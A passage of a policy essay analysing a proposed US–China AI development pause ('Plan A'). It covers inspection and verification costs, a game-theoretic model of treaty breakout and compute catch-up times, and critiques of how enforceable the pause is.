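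Better tools for analysing inspection records could make an agreement harder to reach. They help inspectors detect a forbidden training run, but also let them infer more secrets from the same records, including ones stored years earlier. A country that fears this will hand over less, and its rival, less sure of compliance, will then ask for more access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

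Daley's remedy is equipment that reports only whether a country complied and lets that country check what information left the building. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their draft treaty and consider them acceptable. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that research now could later reduce both the expense and the security worries.

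The risk of exposing secrets may well be the largest part of the monitoring cost in Gan's game. At the start of his main case, monitoring costs each country 57% of its gain from cooperation. That is hard to explain by equipment alone, which adds 1% or less to the price of a data centre. The figure is more plausible if it includes the risk of letting a rival's inspectors into the country's most valuable buildings. If the total cost were 74% higher than Gan assumes, there would be no treaty, so equipment that protects secrets could decide whether one is possible.

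### Plan A's five-year pause

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, has the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and continue developing AI at a controlled pace. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Meanwhile, the two countries jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them into data centres that the other side can audit. AI companies publish how they train their models.

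Month 18.9 is less than a third of the way through a five-year pause. Gan's date doesn't apply directly to Plan A, because his pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, while Plan A's begins much later, around the end of his takeoff period. But growing compute would be a problem in either pause. By his equations, a follower that broke out after 60 months would catch up in about five weeks, and cooperation would hold only if monitoring cost less than a sixth of what he assumes.

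In that calculation, compute grows a thousandfold in five years. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if a deal collapsed, countries might have 10 or 100 times more compute than when they made it. With a hundredfold increase, the catch-up time would be about three months, and monitoring would have to cost less than half of what Gan assumes. Plan A also lets other countries catch up with the frontier, to avoid a monopoly. This makes the rivals more alike, which in Gan's model makes an agreement end sooner.

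The planners argue that a cheat could use only chips that inspectors had not found. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Gan assumes a better-equipped cheat, whose secret programme grows as fast as its country's whole stock of chips. If inspectors kept track of every new chip and the hidden stock never grew, his equations would give a catch-up time of about 15 months whenever the breakout began, so the response window would stop shrinking. A five-year pause therefore depends at least as much on tracking new chips as on finding the remaining old ones.

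The planners are unsure about hidden projects. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions and that more work could improve the analysis a good deal. In the comments, a reader quotes the team's estimate that China could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by the start of the deal. A team member adds that hidden projects are much more worrying if the deal begins after AI can already automate coding. Better methods would make the same hidden chips more useful each year, so Plan A also relies on slowing research into methods.

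Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, disputes the planners' claim that their system is trustless. Each country would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. Friedman also argues that monitoring cannot give a government a reason to stay in the treaty once its leaders or its prospects change. This objection is harder to answer, because a government that no longer wants the treaty doesn't have to cheat in secret. It can expel the inspectors and start using all its declared chips. Everyone would know at once, but both countries would then be racing with far more compute than they had when they stopped.

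People who work on Plan A call this accumulated compute "dry tinder". *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives it as one reason a badly run pause could leave the world worse off, though the essay still says that even a simple slowdown is probably better than none. If the deal breaks down, Kokotajlo wants countries to destroy the data centres built since it was made. A government that has just decided to race will not destroy its own, so its rival would need a way to destroy them, prepared in advance. The planners have also considered limiting chips instead of limiting research into better methods. That would be easier to enforce and would leave less compute for a later race, but the countries would give up some of the rapid economic growth that Plan A offers them for joining.
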